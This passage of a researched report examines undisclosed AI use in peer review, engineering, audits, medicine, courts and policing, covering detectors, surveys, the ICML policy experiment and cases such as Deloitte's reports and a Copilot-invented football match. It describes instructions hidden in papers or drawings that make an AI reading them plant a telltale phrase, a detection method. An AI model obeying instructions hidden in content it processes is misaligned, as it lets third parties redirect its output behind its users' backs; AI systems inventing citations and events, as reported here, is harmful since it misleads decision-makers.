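# Detecting undisclosed AI use in safety-critical decisions and research

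## What counts as undisclosed AI use and why it matters

Undisclosed AI use means that an AI system helped with a piece of work and nobody told the people who rely on that work, though they had a right to know. The system is nearly always a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Professionals now use LLMs in audits, peer reviews (researchers' assessments of each other's papers before publication), expert evidence, police intelligence, medical decisions and tests of whether AI systems are safe. Much of this work feeds into safety-critical decisions, which can injure people or remove a safeguard against serious harm if they are wrong.

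Most disputes over the definition are about who has a right to know what. Sometimes a disclosure rule settles this by stating which AI uses people must declare, to whom and in what detail. In *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), ALLEA, the federation of European academies, lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications as an unacceptable research practice. It also expects reviewers and assessors of research to disclose their AI use. Where no rule exists, the right to know has to come from a contract or from what a signature means in that profession. Intuition is a poor substitute because it differs between readers and writers. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study using short scenarios, found that readers think disclosure necessary more often than writers do. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate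 intent, readers wanted disclosure more and writers wanted it less.

### Neighbouring cases

Some permitted AI use doesn't have to be declared. The journal *Nature* exempts "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure, so a researcher who doesn't mention it under a rule like this has concealed nothing. Sage's *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* requires disclosure of generative tools such as ChatGPT but not of assistive ones such as Grammarly. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that no one should have to declare AI use that only revises existing text, because nobody can enforce such a duty and a declaration may prejudice reviewers against authors who write in a second language.

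Errors in work whose AI use was declared are a separate problem from undisclosed use. Gusev (2026) states in *Twice-Told Critiques*, a study of overlap between peer reviews, that two AI models wrote all of the paper's code and text. If a figure in that paper is wrong, its readers still knew what had produced it.

Some fraud involving AI would still be fraud without it. ALLEA's code defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording them as if they were real", which covers an invented measurement whether a person or an LLM produced it. The code lists hidden AI use separately from fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The separation matters in practice because an investigator tests for fabrication by going back to the data, and for hidden AI use by finding out whether a person or an AI did the thinking. A report with both problems needs two findings.

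### Polishing, drafting, judging

AI help comes at three levels: improving a person's text (polishing), writing the text (drafting), and forming the assessment itself (judging). An invented example shows the difference. An engineer has to assess the hazards of an ammonia refrigeration plant in a food warehouse. Her report will list the ways the plant could hurt someone, rate each for likelihood and severity, and name the safeguard against it. The owner, the insurer and the fire service will all rely on the report.

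Suppose a safety assessor walks a site, finds and rates fourteen hazards, and writes the report in stiff English. If an LLM then smooths the sentences, it is polishing, and every hazard and rating is hers. If she instead gives the model her site notes and ratings and reads through the report it writes, the model is drafting. The ratings are still hers, but the model has determined the emphasis and may have added a plausible sentence she never checked, such as one stating that the ventilation starts automatically when the gas alarm sounds. The model is judging if she uploads the plant drawings, asks it for the hazards and their ratings, and signs after changing two ratings in a list that looks sensible to her.

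*Delegating Before Learning* (2026) describes a similar range of roles for AI among students who use it for professional messages: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. At some point along this range, the writer becomes "the reviewer of text the system authored". Declaration forms tend to make fewer distinctions. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* proposes three options: no generative AI, copy-editing only, or substantive use with a description. Drafting and judging both fall under the last option, so the description has to distinguish them.

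A finished document often cannot show whether a person or an AI did the reasoning behind it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, points out that two tables of failure modes can look identical when one rests on thorough human reasoning and the other on AI suggestions that somebody accepted. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) makes the same observation about peer review, where the same writing pattern can come from using AI to polish an independent assessment or to generate one with little checking.

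It would be a mistake to conclude that AI help with judging always makes the work worse. For Siddique a great deal depends on who goes first. Take an engineer who alone would find 85% of the safety-critical issues and an AI that would find 65%. If the engineer finishes her own list and then asks the AI what she missed, Siddique's model gives about 90% between them. If the AI goes first and she reviews its list, the result is 68%, worse than the engineer alone. The drop comes from multiplying several losses. The AI's list narrows what she thinks of (a factor of 0.8), checking it uses up most of her effort (0.3), she doubts findings that the AI lacks (0.7), and management cuts her time (0.6). That leaves about a tenth of her usual ability to catch what the AI missed:

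0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

Siddique chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured them in real safety work, so the percentages can't be treated as findings. They do show why the declaration "AI was used" is nearly useless for a hazard assessment.

### The accountability argument

The case against hidden AI use starts with what an engineer's signature means. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) allows engineers to sign only documents prepared under their "direction and control". NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies this rule to a scenario in which Engineer A uses AI software to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans without telling the client. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, and the society's ethics board accepted that it stayed under Engineer A's control, though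 the board objected to the upload of confidential data and to missing citations. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found a violation in the handling of the plans, because reviewing a design afterward, without having taken part in it, does not amount to being in charge of it.

Licensing bodies take a similar position. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors holds engineers fully responsible however much AI assistance they use. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. So when the refrigeration engineer signs, she tells her readers that she formed the judgement and can explain it.

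If the model made the judgments, both statements are false. She cannot explain why a leak in the loading bay counts as "unlikely", because she never decided that it was. Both statements remain true if the model only polished her prose. If it drafted the text, whether they are true depends on how well she checked the draft. The argument therefore applies most strongly to undisclosed judging and hardly at all to undisclosed polishing.

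One consequence of undisclosed AI use is that readers check the wrong things. Few readers have time to check everything, so they rely on signs of care, and clear writing used to be a fair sign of clear thought. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) gives an example from SODA 2027, an algorithms conference whose rules guarantee only that a paper's abstract, first ten pages and references will be read. At least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. One of them earned positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening and had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. This is one committee member's account of one pile, but polished writing can mislead readers however common such papers are.

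Disclosing AI use also helps readers know where to look for errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviews had 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviews did not share, including losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements.

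Hidden use also undermines second opinions. An owner who worries about the ammonia plant may pay another engineer for a separate assessment, but if both engineers asked the same model, the two assessments are not independent. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in 3%. (The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious points.) Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models made more similar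 errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models in these studies are older, but the link between accuracy and similar errors gives little reason to expect that better models will diverge.

Something similar may already be happening in real peer review. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gusev found that the overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the rise. Overlap also grew, from 10.8% to 14.5%, between reviews in which a detector found no sign of AI.

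Finally, when AI use is undisclosed, nobody can trace an error to its cause. Suppose ammonia escapes in a way the report didn't cover. If the omission was the engineer's, the remedy concerns her training and her other reports, but if it came from the model, every assessment that relied on the same model may have the same gap, and nobody knows which assessments those are. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a standard hazard-analysis method to AI-assisted safety tools, and the hazards it lists include an unlogged model call and two documents silently attributed to different model versions. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) say one reason for disclosure is that it leaves investigators a documented record, though they would require it only for substantial and deliberate uses.

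### The objection that only quality matters

In *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, Stefanacci (2026) rejects most of this. In 2023 Stefanacci published a letter in a geriatrics journal that ChatGPT had written almost entirely from a single prompt, with only one word edited. It passed peer review. Stefanacci argues that no journal makes authors declare that software ran their statistics, and that what drafted their prose shouldn't matter either. Instead, editors should ask whether the author can defend everything in the signed work. Stefanacci also objects that a yes-or-no declaration treats an expert who steered a text through many versions the same as a user who pasted in the first output.

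Some evidence supports Stefanacci's view. Scientists recruited by Kim, Yoon and colleagues rated 60.0% of criticisms from a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. If the AI's work is better, it is fair to ask what the reader loses when its use is undisclosed.

Readers lose very little from undisclosed AI use when they can check the work easily and completely. Software can confirm a formal proof line by line, and anyone with the data can rerun a regression. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes mathematical arguments as open to independent verification without proprietary knowledge or equipment. For work like this, knowing whether AI was used may matter for credit, but it doesn't help readers judge correctness. However, this applies only when readers can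 check the work in practice. Kretschmer's referees could in principle have checked every line of the empty proofs, but they were required to read only a limited number of pages.

A hazard assessment fails the condition outright. As Siddique explains, nobody can verify before a system goes into use that an analysis has found every way it could cause harm. Incidents reveal the gaps, often years later. There is also no model answer to compare the analysis with, since five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. The fire service cannot inspect the quality of the ammonia report directly and has to infer it from who did the work and how. Someone who says that only quality matters is therefore relying on the evidence that concealment removes. Stefanacci's own test has the same problem, because an engineer who let the model choose the ratings cannot defend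 them, but a reader who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. High average quality does not restore independence either, because three reviews from one excellent model are still much closer to one review than to three. Kim, Yoon and colleagues themselves conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones rather than replace them.

The profession has not settled the point. The NSPE board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, just as with other design software. That is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, which said that AI had "fundamentally shaped" the documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit. The plans were unsafe whatever the contract said, but under the board's conclusion, Engineer A's silence counts as undisclosed AI use only if the contract required disclosure.

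### Error rates and kinds of evidence

The reliability of a positive test for hidden AI use depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of true AI cases that a method flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the forbidden use occurred.

MELD, the detector Gusev used, flagged all of 5,000 AI-generated reviews. From any one source, it flagged at most 0.4% of the reviews written before 2023, when hardly any reviewer could have used an LLM. The second figure is low partly because Gusev set the threshold so that only one in a thousand old reviews would exceed it. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had only polished. Those flags are correct under a total ban on AI, but they are false positives under a policy that lets reviewers use AI to improve their wording and forbids using it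 to produce the content. The false positive rate therefore depends on the policy. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) calls polishing private and largely unobservable, so it is also hard to learn how many people do it and how.

The base rate of undisclosed AI use matters because even a detector that rarely errs may flag more honest engineers than dishonest ones when very few engineers use AI this way.

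A checker who doubts the ammonia report can look for four kinds of evidence:

- What people say. The engineer may declare her AI use or admit it when asked, and a colleague may report it. Testimony can reach the judging level directly, but it depends on honesty. Researchers who took part in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often saw disclosure as an honour system with no means of verification.
- Marks planted beforehand. The owner could hide an instruction in the plant drawings, invisible to a human reader, that makes an AI leave a recognisable phrase in its output. An AI company can build in a model watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's text that a key holder can test for. Either way, someone has to act before the model writes a word.
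- The text itself. An AI-text detector estimates from the text alone whether an AI wrote it, and stylometry identifies who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style. The checker always has the text, but style says little about who chose the ratings.
- Records of how the work came about. A provenance record consists of drafts, edit history, prompts and system logs. Dated site notes listing the fourteen hazards, older than the first prompt, would go a long way towards clearing the engineer. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors already requires engineers to keep data inputs and outputs for this purpose. Where no such duty exists, missing records prove little.

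## How common hidden AI use is and whether it changes outcomes

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned many of its reviewers from using LLMs at all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three very different measures of how often reviewers broke the ban. Instructions hidden in the papers exposed AI use in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed about 48% of reviews of papers under the ban as AI-generated or as a mixture of human and AI writing.

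These numbers measure different things. The hidden instructions caught only reviewers who uploaded the file and left the planted phrase in the review, the survey counted only those who answered and admitted using AI, and the detector responded only to wording. The ban also exempted reviewers who used AI inadvertently through a spelling or grammar checker, so some of the 48% may not have broken the rules.

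Most of the good data comes from peer review because ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Hazard assessments and audit files mostly stay inside companies, so researchers have to infer the rate of hidden use in safety-critical work from other fields.

### What people admit

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covers workplaces in general. It found that almost half of employees admit to using AI in ways that break their employer's policies, and that over half avoid revealing when they use it and present its output as their own. The survey had 48,340 respondents, but the workplace findings are based only on those with jobs, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

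Those answers cover much more than undisclosed AI use in the strict sense. An employee who doesn't mention that AI wrote an email to a colleague has usually concealed nothing the colleague had a right to know. Only two in five employees said any policy guided the use of generative AI, so some of the admitted breaches probably concern older rules, such as those on confidential data.

A newer survey suggests that concealment is falling, at least in the United States. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) reports that the share of workers who admit to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The software vendor WalkMe commissioned the survey of 2,037 working adults. Workers may have become more open, or they may have started to think of AI output as their own work. The survey can't show which explanation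 is right, though Fortune leans towards the second.

NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) summarises a survey by the publisher Frontiers of roughly 1,600 researchers, over half of whom had used AI when peer reviewing. The share was 77% in China, 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, so the overall figure depends a lot on where the respondents came from. The most common purpose was writing the report (59%), which could mean either polishing or drafting. These figures don't show how many reviewers broke a rule or hid their AI use.

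The ICML survey comes closer to measuring hidden use because every reviewer had a stated rule to follow. Of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban, 165 reported using an LLM. Others worked under a permissive policy, which let them use LLMs to understand a paper and to polish their own text but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Of these 425 reviewers, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use:

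- 24.2% had brainstormed feedback or questions with an LLM.
- 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review.
- 14.8% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses.

The policy did not mention checking a paper's technical correctness, although this is hard to describe as anything but judging. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 40.7% had used an LLM for it.

Only about 7% of the conference's reviewers and chairs responded, and the organisers left out the people they had already caught. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of the reviewers who answered the question about awards, compared with 25% of all reviewers. When Kim, Deng and colleagues corrected for this, the two rates changed little (23.3% and 35.9%). Reweighting cannot correct for people who broke the ban and preferred not to say so, so 22.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

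### Estimating the AI share of a body of text

Researchers can avoid relying on honesty by estimating how much of a large collection of text came from AI, without deciding who wrote any particular document. The usual method, which Liang and colleagues introduced for peer reviews in 2024, treats the collection as a mixture:

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α is the AI share. The researcher measures how often each word occurs in human-written text and in text an LLM wrote on request. The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed word counts most likely.

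Take a single word that makes up 0.1% of human text, 2.0% of AI text and 0.48% of the sample:

0.48 = (1 − α) × 0.1 + α × 2.0

0.38 = 1.9 × α

α = 0.2

In a sample of 100,000 words, this word appears 480 times. The expected count would be 100 if people had written everything and 2,000 if AI had. If AI wrote a fraction α = 0.2 of the text, the expected count is 480, so this value makes the observed count most likely. Real studies do this with a whole vocabulary. Different words never give exactly the same estimate, so the studies use the α that best fits all the words together.

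An α of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the authors let an LLM write everything, or that every author let it write a fifth. The difference matters to anyone worried about hidden judging. The estimate also depends on the reference samples of human and AI text. Suppose newer models use the word half as often, at 1.0%. The true α is then 0.42, but a researcher with the old AI sample still gets 0.2. If instead the models' usage hasn't changed but human writers have picked the word up from AI text and now use it at 0.2%, the true α is only 0.16.

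Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the method to individual documents, counting any text with an α above 0.15 as LLM-aided. In the latest ICLR round they studied, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers exceeded that threshold. Their AI reference text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that the method may therefore miss some use of other models.

Excess-vocabulary studies estimate AI use without needing a sample of AI text. They find words that suddenly became popular after ChatGPT's release and compare their frequency with the earlier trend. If a word used to appear in 2% of abstracts and now appears in 12%, and nothing else explains the rise, then AI helped write at least 10% of abstracts. The true share could be higher because some AI-assisted abstracts lack the word. The estimate may exceed the true share once people start imitating AI vocabulary,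 and it becomes too low once authors learn which words to delete.

### The cancer journals

A detector can also be used to estimate how common AI use is in a body of text if someone first checks its false positive rate on text from before ChatGPT. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, did this for ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. They ran a detector over 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. Among the texts from before ChatGPT, it falsely flagged 0.22% of abstracts and 0.03% of reviewer comments.

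In 2024 the detector found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewer comments. The share of abstracts ranged from 12–15% at three journals to 28–33% at two others. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to use AI. This is consistent with much of the AI use being translation or language editing, which the detector could not distinguish from text that an AI had written from scratch.

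The journals banned generative AI in peer review in late 2023. Detections in reviewer comments dipped in the last quarter of that year and then resumed rising steadily. Evanko and Di Natale describe the dip as more than 50%, but the counts they give fell from 46 to 34, or about 26%. With counts this small, a drop of 12 could be due to chance. The later rise is more reliable evidence, and it suggests that the ban had little lasting effect.

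These figures also show why undeclared AI use in papers is hard to measure. Subtracting declared use from estimated use does not give the number of authors who hid something. Suppose a detector flags 23 of every 100 abstracts at a journal and 5 of every 100 papers declare AI help. The difference of 18 would include authors who only used AI to correct their English, which journals such as *Nature* exempt from disclosure. Some of the 5 declarations may also concern code or figures in papers whose abstracts the detector did not flag. A sound count has to match declarations to detector results paper by paper and then apply the journal's disclosure rule at the time.

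### The claim that AI wrote 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews

ICLR has been the subject of more of these estimates than any other venue. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on ICLR reviews from 2021 and imitations written by a DeepSeek model. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022, none of 1,887 from 2023, 133 of 1,818 (7%) from 2024 and 392 of 1,961 (20%) from 2025. The same approach flagged 12% of reviews from the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025. Latona and colleagues had earlier estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were LLM-assisted, as cited in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

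| ICLR round | What the method counted | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Sentences that ChatGPT substantially modified | 10.6% | Liang and colleagues, cited by Shen and Wang |
| 2024 | Reviews with LLM assistance | at least 15.8% | Latona and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 7.3% | Shen and Wang |
| 2025 | Reviews with α above 0.15 | 26.7% | Sharma and colleagues |
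| 2025 | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 20.0% | Shen and Wang |
| 2026 | Reviews classed as fully AI-generated | about 21% | Pangram Labs, cited by Shen and Wang |
| 2026 | Reviews with any sign of AI use | more than half | Pangram Labs, cited by Shen and Wang |

The 21% figure comes from Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, and became widely known through a news article in *Nature*. Shen and Wang found 20% for the previous year's round, so their result does not confirm the 21%.

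The dispute is mostly about whether the flagged reviews were fully AI-generated. Good detectors rarely flag reviews from before ChatGPT, so ordinary false positives probably don't explain a number this large. Polishing is a much more serious problem, because the five detectors that Saha and colleagues tested, in work that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, often flagged polished human reviews, as did MELD. If 40% of reviewers had an LLM polish a review they had written themselves, and the detector called a quarter of those reviews fully AI-generated, that would account for 10 of the 21 percentage points. Both inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The 21% is decent evidence that AI wording was very common at ICLR 2026, but without the real inputs it can't be read as the share of reviewers who let an LLM judge the paper for them.

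### Court filings

Legal writing is harder for detectors because it repeats standard phrases and uses a narrow vocabulary. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Interpreting a single percentage for AI use in a specialist field therefore requires knowing how the researchers chose the settings.

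The Stanford team chose theirs with the help of filings that almost certainly involved AI. In nearly 1,000 of these, judges had found citations to nonexistent cases, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The researchers then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection cases. Focal News reports that the share among people without a lawyer in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a third of complaints from attorneys also showed signs of AI.

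This is good evidence of a steep rise. The level is less certain, because the calibration relies on people who filed invented citations without checking them. A careful lawyer who edits an AI draft may produce text that resembles neither group, which the method would tend to miss. The study also could not show whether the AI had chosen the legal argument or only worded it, or whether the filer had to declare the AI use to anyone. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who was not involved in the study, told reporters that using AI in drafting does not indicate the quality of the work.

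The rise appears smaller in federal courts, though the measure is cruder. *The New Pro Se* (2026) scores complaints on variation in sentence length, range of vocabulary and number of typical AI words, then subtracts the share that already scored high before the public had AI tools. The net increase was 13.9% for free-form complaints and 4.3% for those on standard forms. The study treats the measure as a proxy rather than a detector. A study by MIT and the University of Southern California estimates that one in five complaints contain AI-generated text, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to detector-based counts of this kind, partly because detectors disproportionately flag people who write in a second language, as many litigants without lawyers do.

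Court filing counts offer some evidence of AI use without relying on detectors. *Pro Se Automation* finds that the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases filed without a lawyer rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, after a long period at about 11%. The timing fits AI use, but the counts don't show whether people used AI to write their complaints.

### Whether AI use changes decisions

ICML built a randomised experiment into its 2026 reviewing round, and Kim, Deng and colleagues analysed the results. The experiment excluded the 7,041 papers whose authors had insisted on the ban. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, the researchers randomly moved 10% (1,686 papers) to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review them. The remaining 15,191 could have reviewers under either policy.

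| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality rating by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

Decisions, scores and confidence hardly differed between policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs (senior researchers who oversee each paper's review) rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference in ratings.

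The researchers also randomised reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose papers all allowed LLMs, assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. For 940 papers, at least one reviewer came from each group, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper. The permissive-policy reviews were 199 characters longer on average. Scores differed by 0.002 points, and the quality ratings did not differ noticeably. Pangram classified 48.2% of the ban group's reviews as human-written, against 35.4% of the permissive group's.

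The experiment randomised the policy on LLMs, not their use, so it does not show that AI use makes no difference to peer review. Many reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway, and some under the permissive policy did not. By Pangram's estimates, moving a paper to the ban lowered the share of its reviews with AI text by about 22 percentage points, from 63% to 41%. Comparing scores under the two policies would therefore show only about a fifth of any effect of AI use.

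The difference in mean scores was about 0.01 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. Dividing by 0.22 gives a range for the effect of AI use, from roughly 0.1 points lower to 0.2 points higher on the six-point scale. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on scores but not a modest one. By the same calculation, switching a paper's reviews from all human to all AI-assisted could raise or lower its chance of acceptance by as much as about ten percentage points. These calculations assume that Pangram's classifications are accurate and that the policy affected scores only through AI use.

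Observational studies find that LLM-assisted peer reviews give modestly higher scores. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, where scores run up to 10. LLM-aided reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-aided papers 0.63 points higher. After accounting for paper quality, the researchers attributed the larger gap to leniency towards weak papers in general, rather than favouritism towards LLM-aided papers, which were more often weak. Latona and colleagues also found that LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores, and that papers with such reviews were more likely to be accepted.

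These comparisons are weakened because reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI. A reviewer who is short of time or unsure of the subject may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to give a safe middling score. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. The experiment avoids that problem, but its contrast is diluted. The two sets of results are compatible, since 0.25 points on ICLR's longer scale is equivalent to about 0.14 on ICML's, which is within the range that the experiment could not rule out.

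Outcomes also seem to depend on how much of the work the AI does. When Sharma and colleagues had LLMs write whole reviews, the scores were too close together to separate good papers from bad. Scores from human reviewers who used LLMs were much less tightly bunched. ICML's permissive policy forbade reviewers from delegating the assessment to an LLM, and most reported following the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when an AI does the judging.

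AI use may also change what reviewers write about without changing the score. Wu and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference, contained more summary and less discussion of originality. Area chairs might not rate a review lower for this. In the ICML experiment, they rated how good a review looked to them, and nobody checked whether its criticisms were correct.

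Average outcomes can also stay the same while individual ones change. If AI use led reviewers to accept some weak papers and reject an equal number of strong ones, the acceptance rate would not change. Peer review partly protects against one reviewer's lapse because a paper typically gets three or four reviews, which an area chair weighs. An engineer who signs a hazard assessment alone has no such protection, so ICML's near-zero result offers little reassurance about her work.

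## Cases in auditing, government, policing, medicine and the courts

Outside peer review, most evidence about undisclosed AI use comes from individual cases that reached the press, a parliament or a court. These cases show how hidden AI output gets into a decision and how people respond once it is discovered. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most became public only after the AI had made up something that outsiders could check.

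### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review of the automated penalties in the country's welfare system, which it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for $290,000. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field. He had never heard of the book and took it for an AI's invention. The report also cited nonexistent work by other experts and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

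Rudge alerted the media, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in late August. A revised version, dated 26 September, appeared on the department's website in early October without announcement. It left out the invented material and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system, in producing the report. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, though a senator wanted the whole fee repaid.

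Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, but this is hard to judge from outside. Any finding that rested on an invented source lost its support when the source was removed. If none did, the invented sources only made the report look better supported, and they misled any reader who took them for evidence. The department most needed to know whether the AI only supplied references or also helped to form the findings, and knowing which tool Deloitte used doesn't settle that.

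Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page report on health care staffing, which Newfoundland and Labrador released in May 2025. The province, which was short of nurses and doctors, had paid just under $1.6 million for advice on matters such as virtual care and incentives to keep staff. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from papers that do not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Some of the invented papers listed real researchers as authors. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, found her name on one alongside six others, only three of whom she had worked with.

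Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations. Taken at face value, this means that somebody made the claims first and then had an AI look for papers to support them. Even a real paper found this way would have been weak evidence, because nobody had looked for papers that contradicted the claims. In late November 2025 the report was still on the government's website, the province had not commented, and nobody had announced a refund.

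### Financial audits and clinical work

Rudge could catch Deloitte because the department published the whole report, including its references. Outsiders can check much less of a financial audit, because the published opinion is short and mostly standard wording, and the audit firm keeps the working papers containing its judgements private. If an auditor asks a chatbot whether a company has valued its stock sensibly and copies the answer into those papers, there are no fake references for outsiders to spot. An error may emerge only if the company collapses and investigators read the papers.

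Audit firms may not know how much undisclosed AI use goes on. Paoli reports that in June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected audit quality. The warning does not show that auditors hid their AI use or that any audit was wrong. But the firms were best placed to find such cases and were not measuring the tools' effect, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are no problems.

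Outsiders have even less to check in clinical decisions. A hospital doctor might describe a patient's symptoms to an unapproved chatbot on her phone and prescribe what it suggests. Her note would record a diagnosis and a drug, just as if she had worked them out herself. Nobody would have a reason to ask if the patient recovered. If the patient were harmed, an inquiry would compare the treatment with good practice and could find her at fault without learning that a chatbot was involved. The Melbourne and KPMG survey of employees covers workplaces in general and gives little information about hospital wards. The Newfoundland report came to light because it was a published document about health care, with references.

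### West Midlands Police and the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

In policing, an AI error entered a decision about public safety and was discovered too late to change the decision. The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety, decided that away fans could not attend. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concludes that West Midlands Police were the main driver of the decision.

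The best-known error was in a paper for the group's meeting on 24 October, in which the police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The match never happened. It was generated by Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that someone in the force had used for a search.

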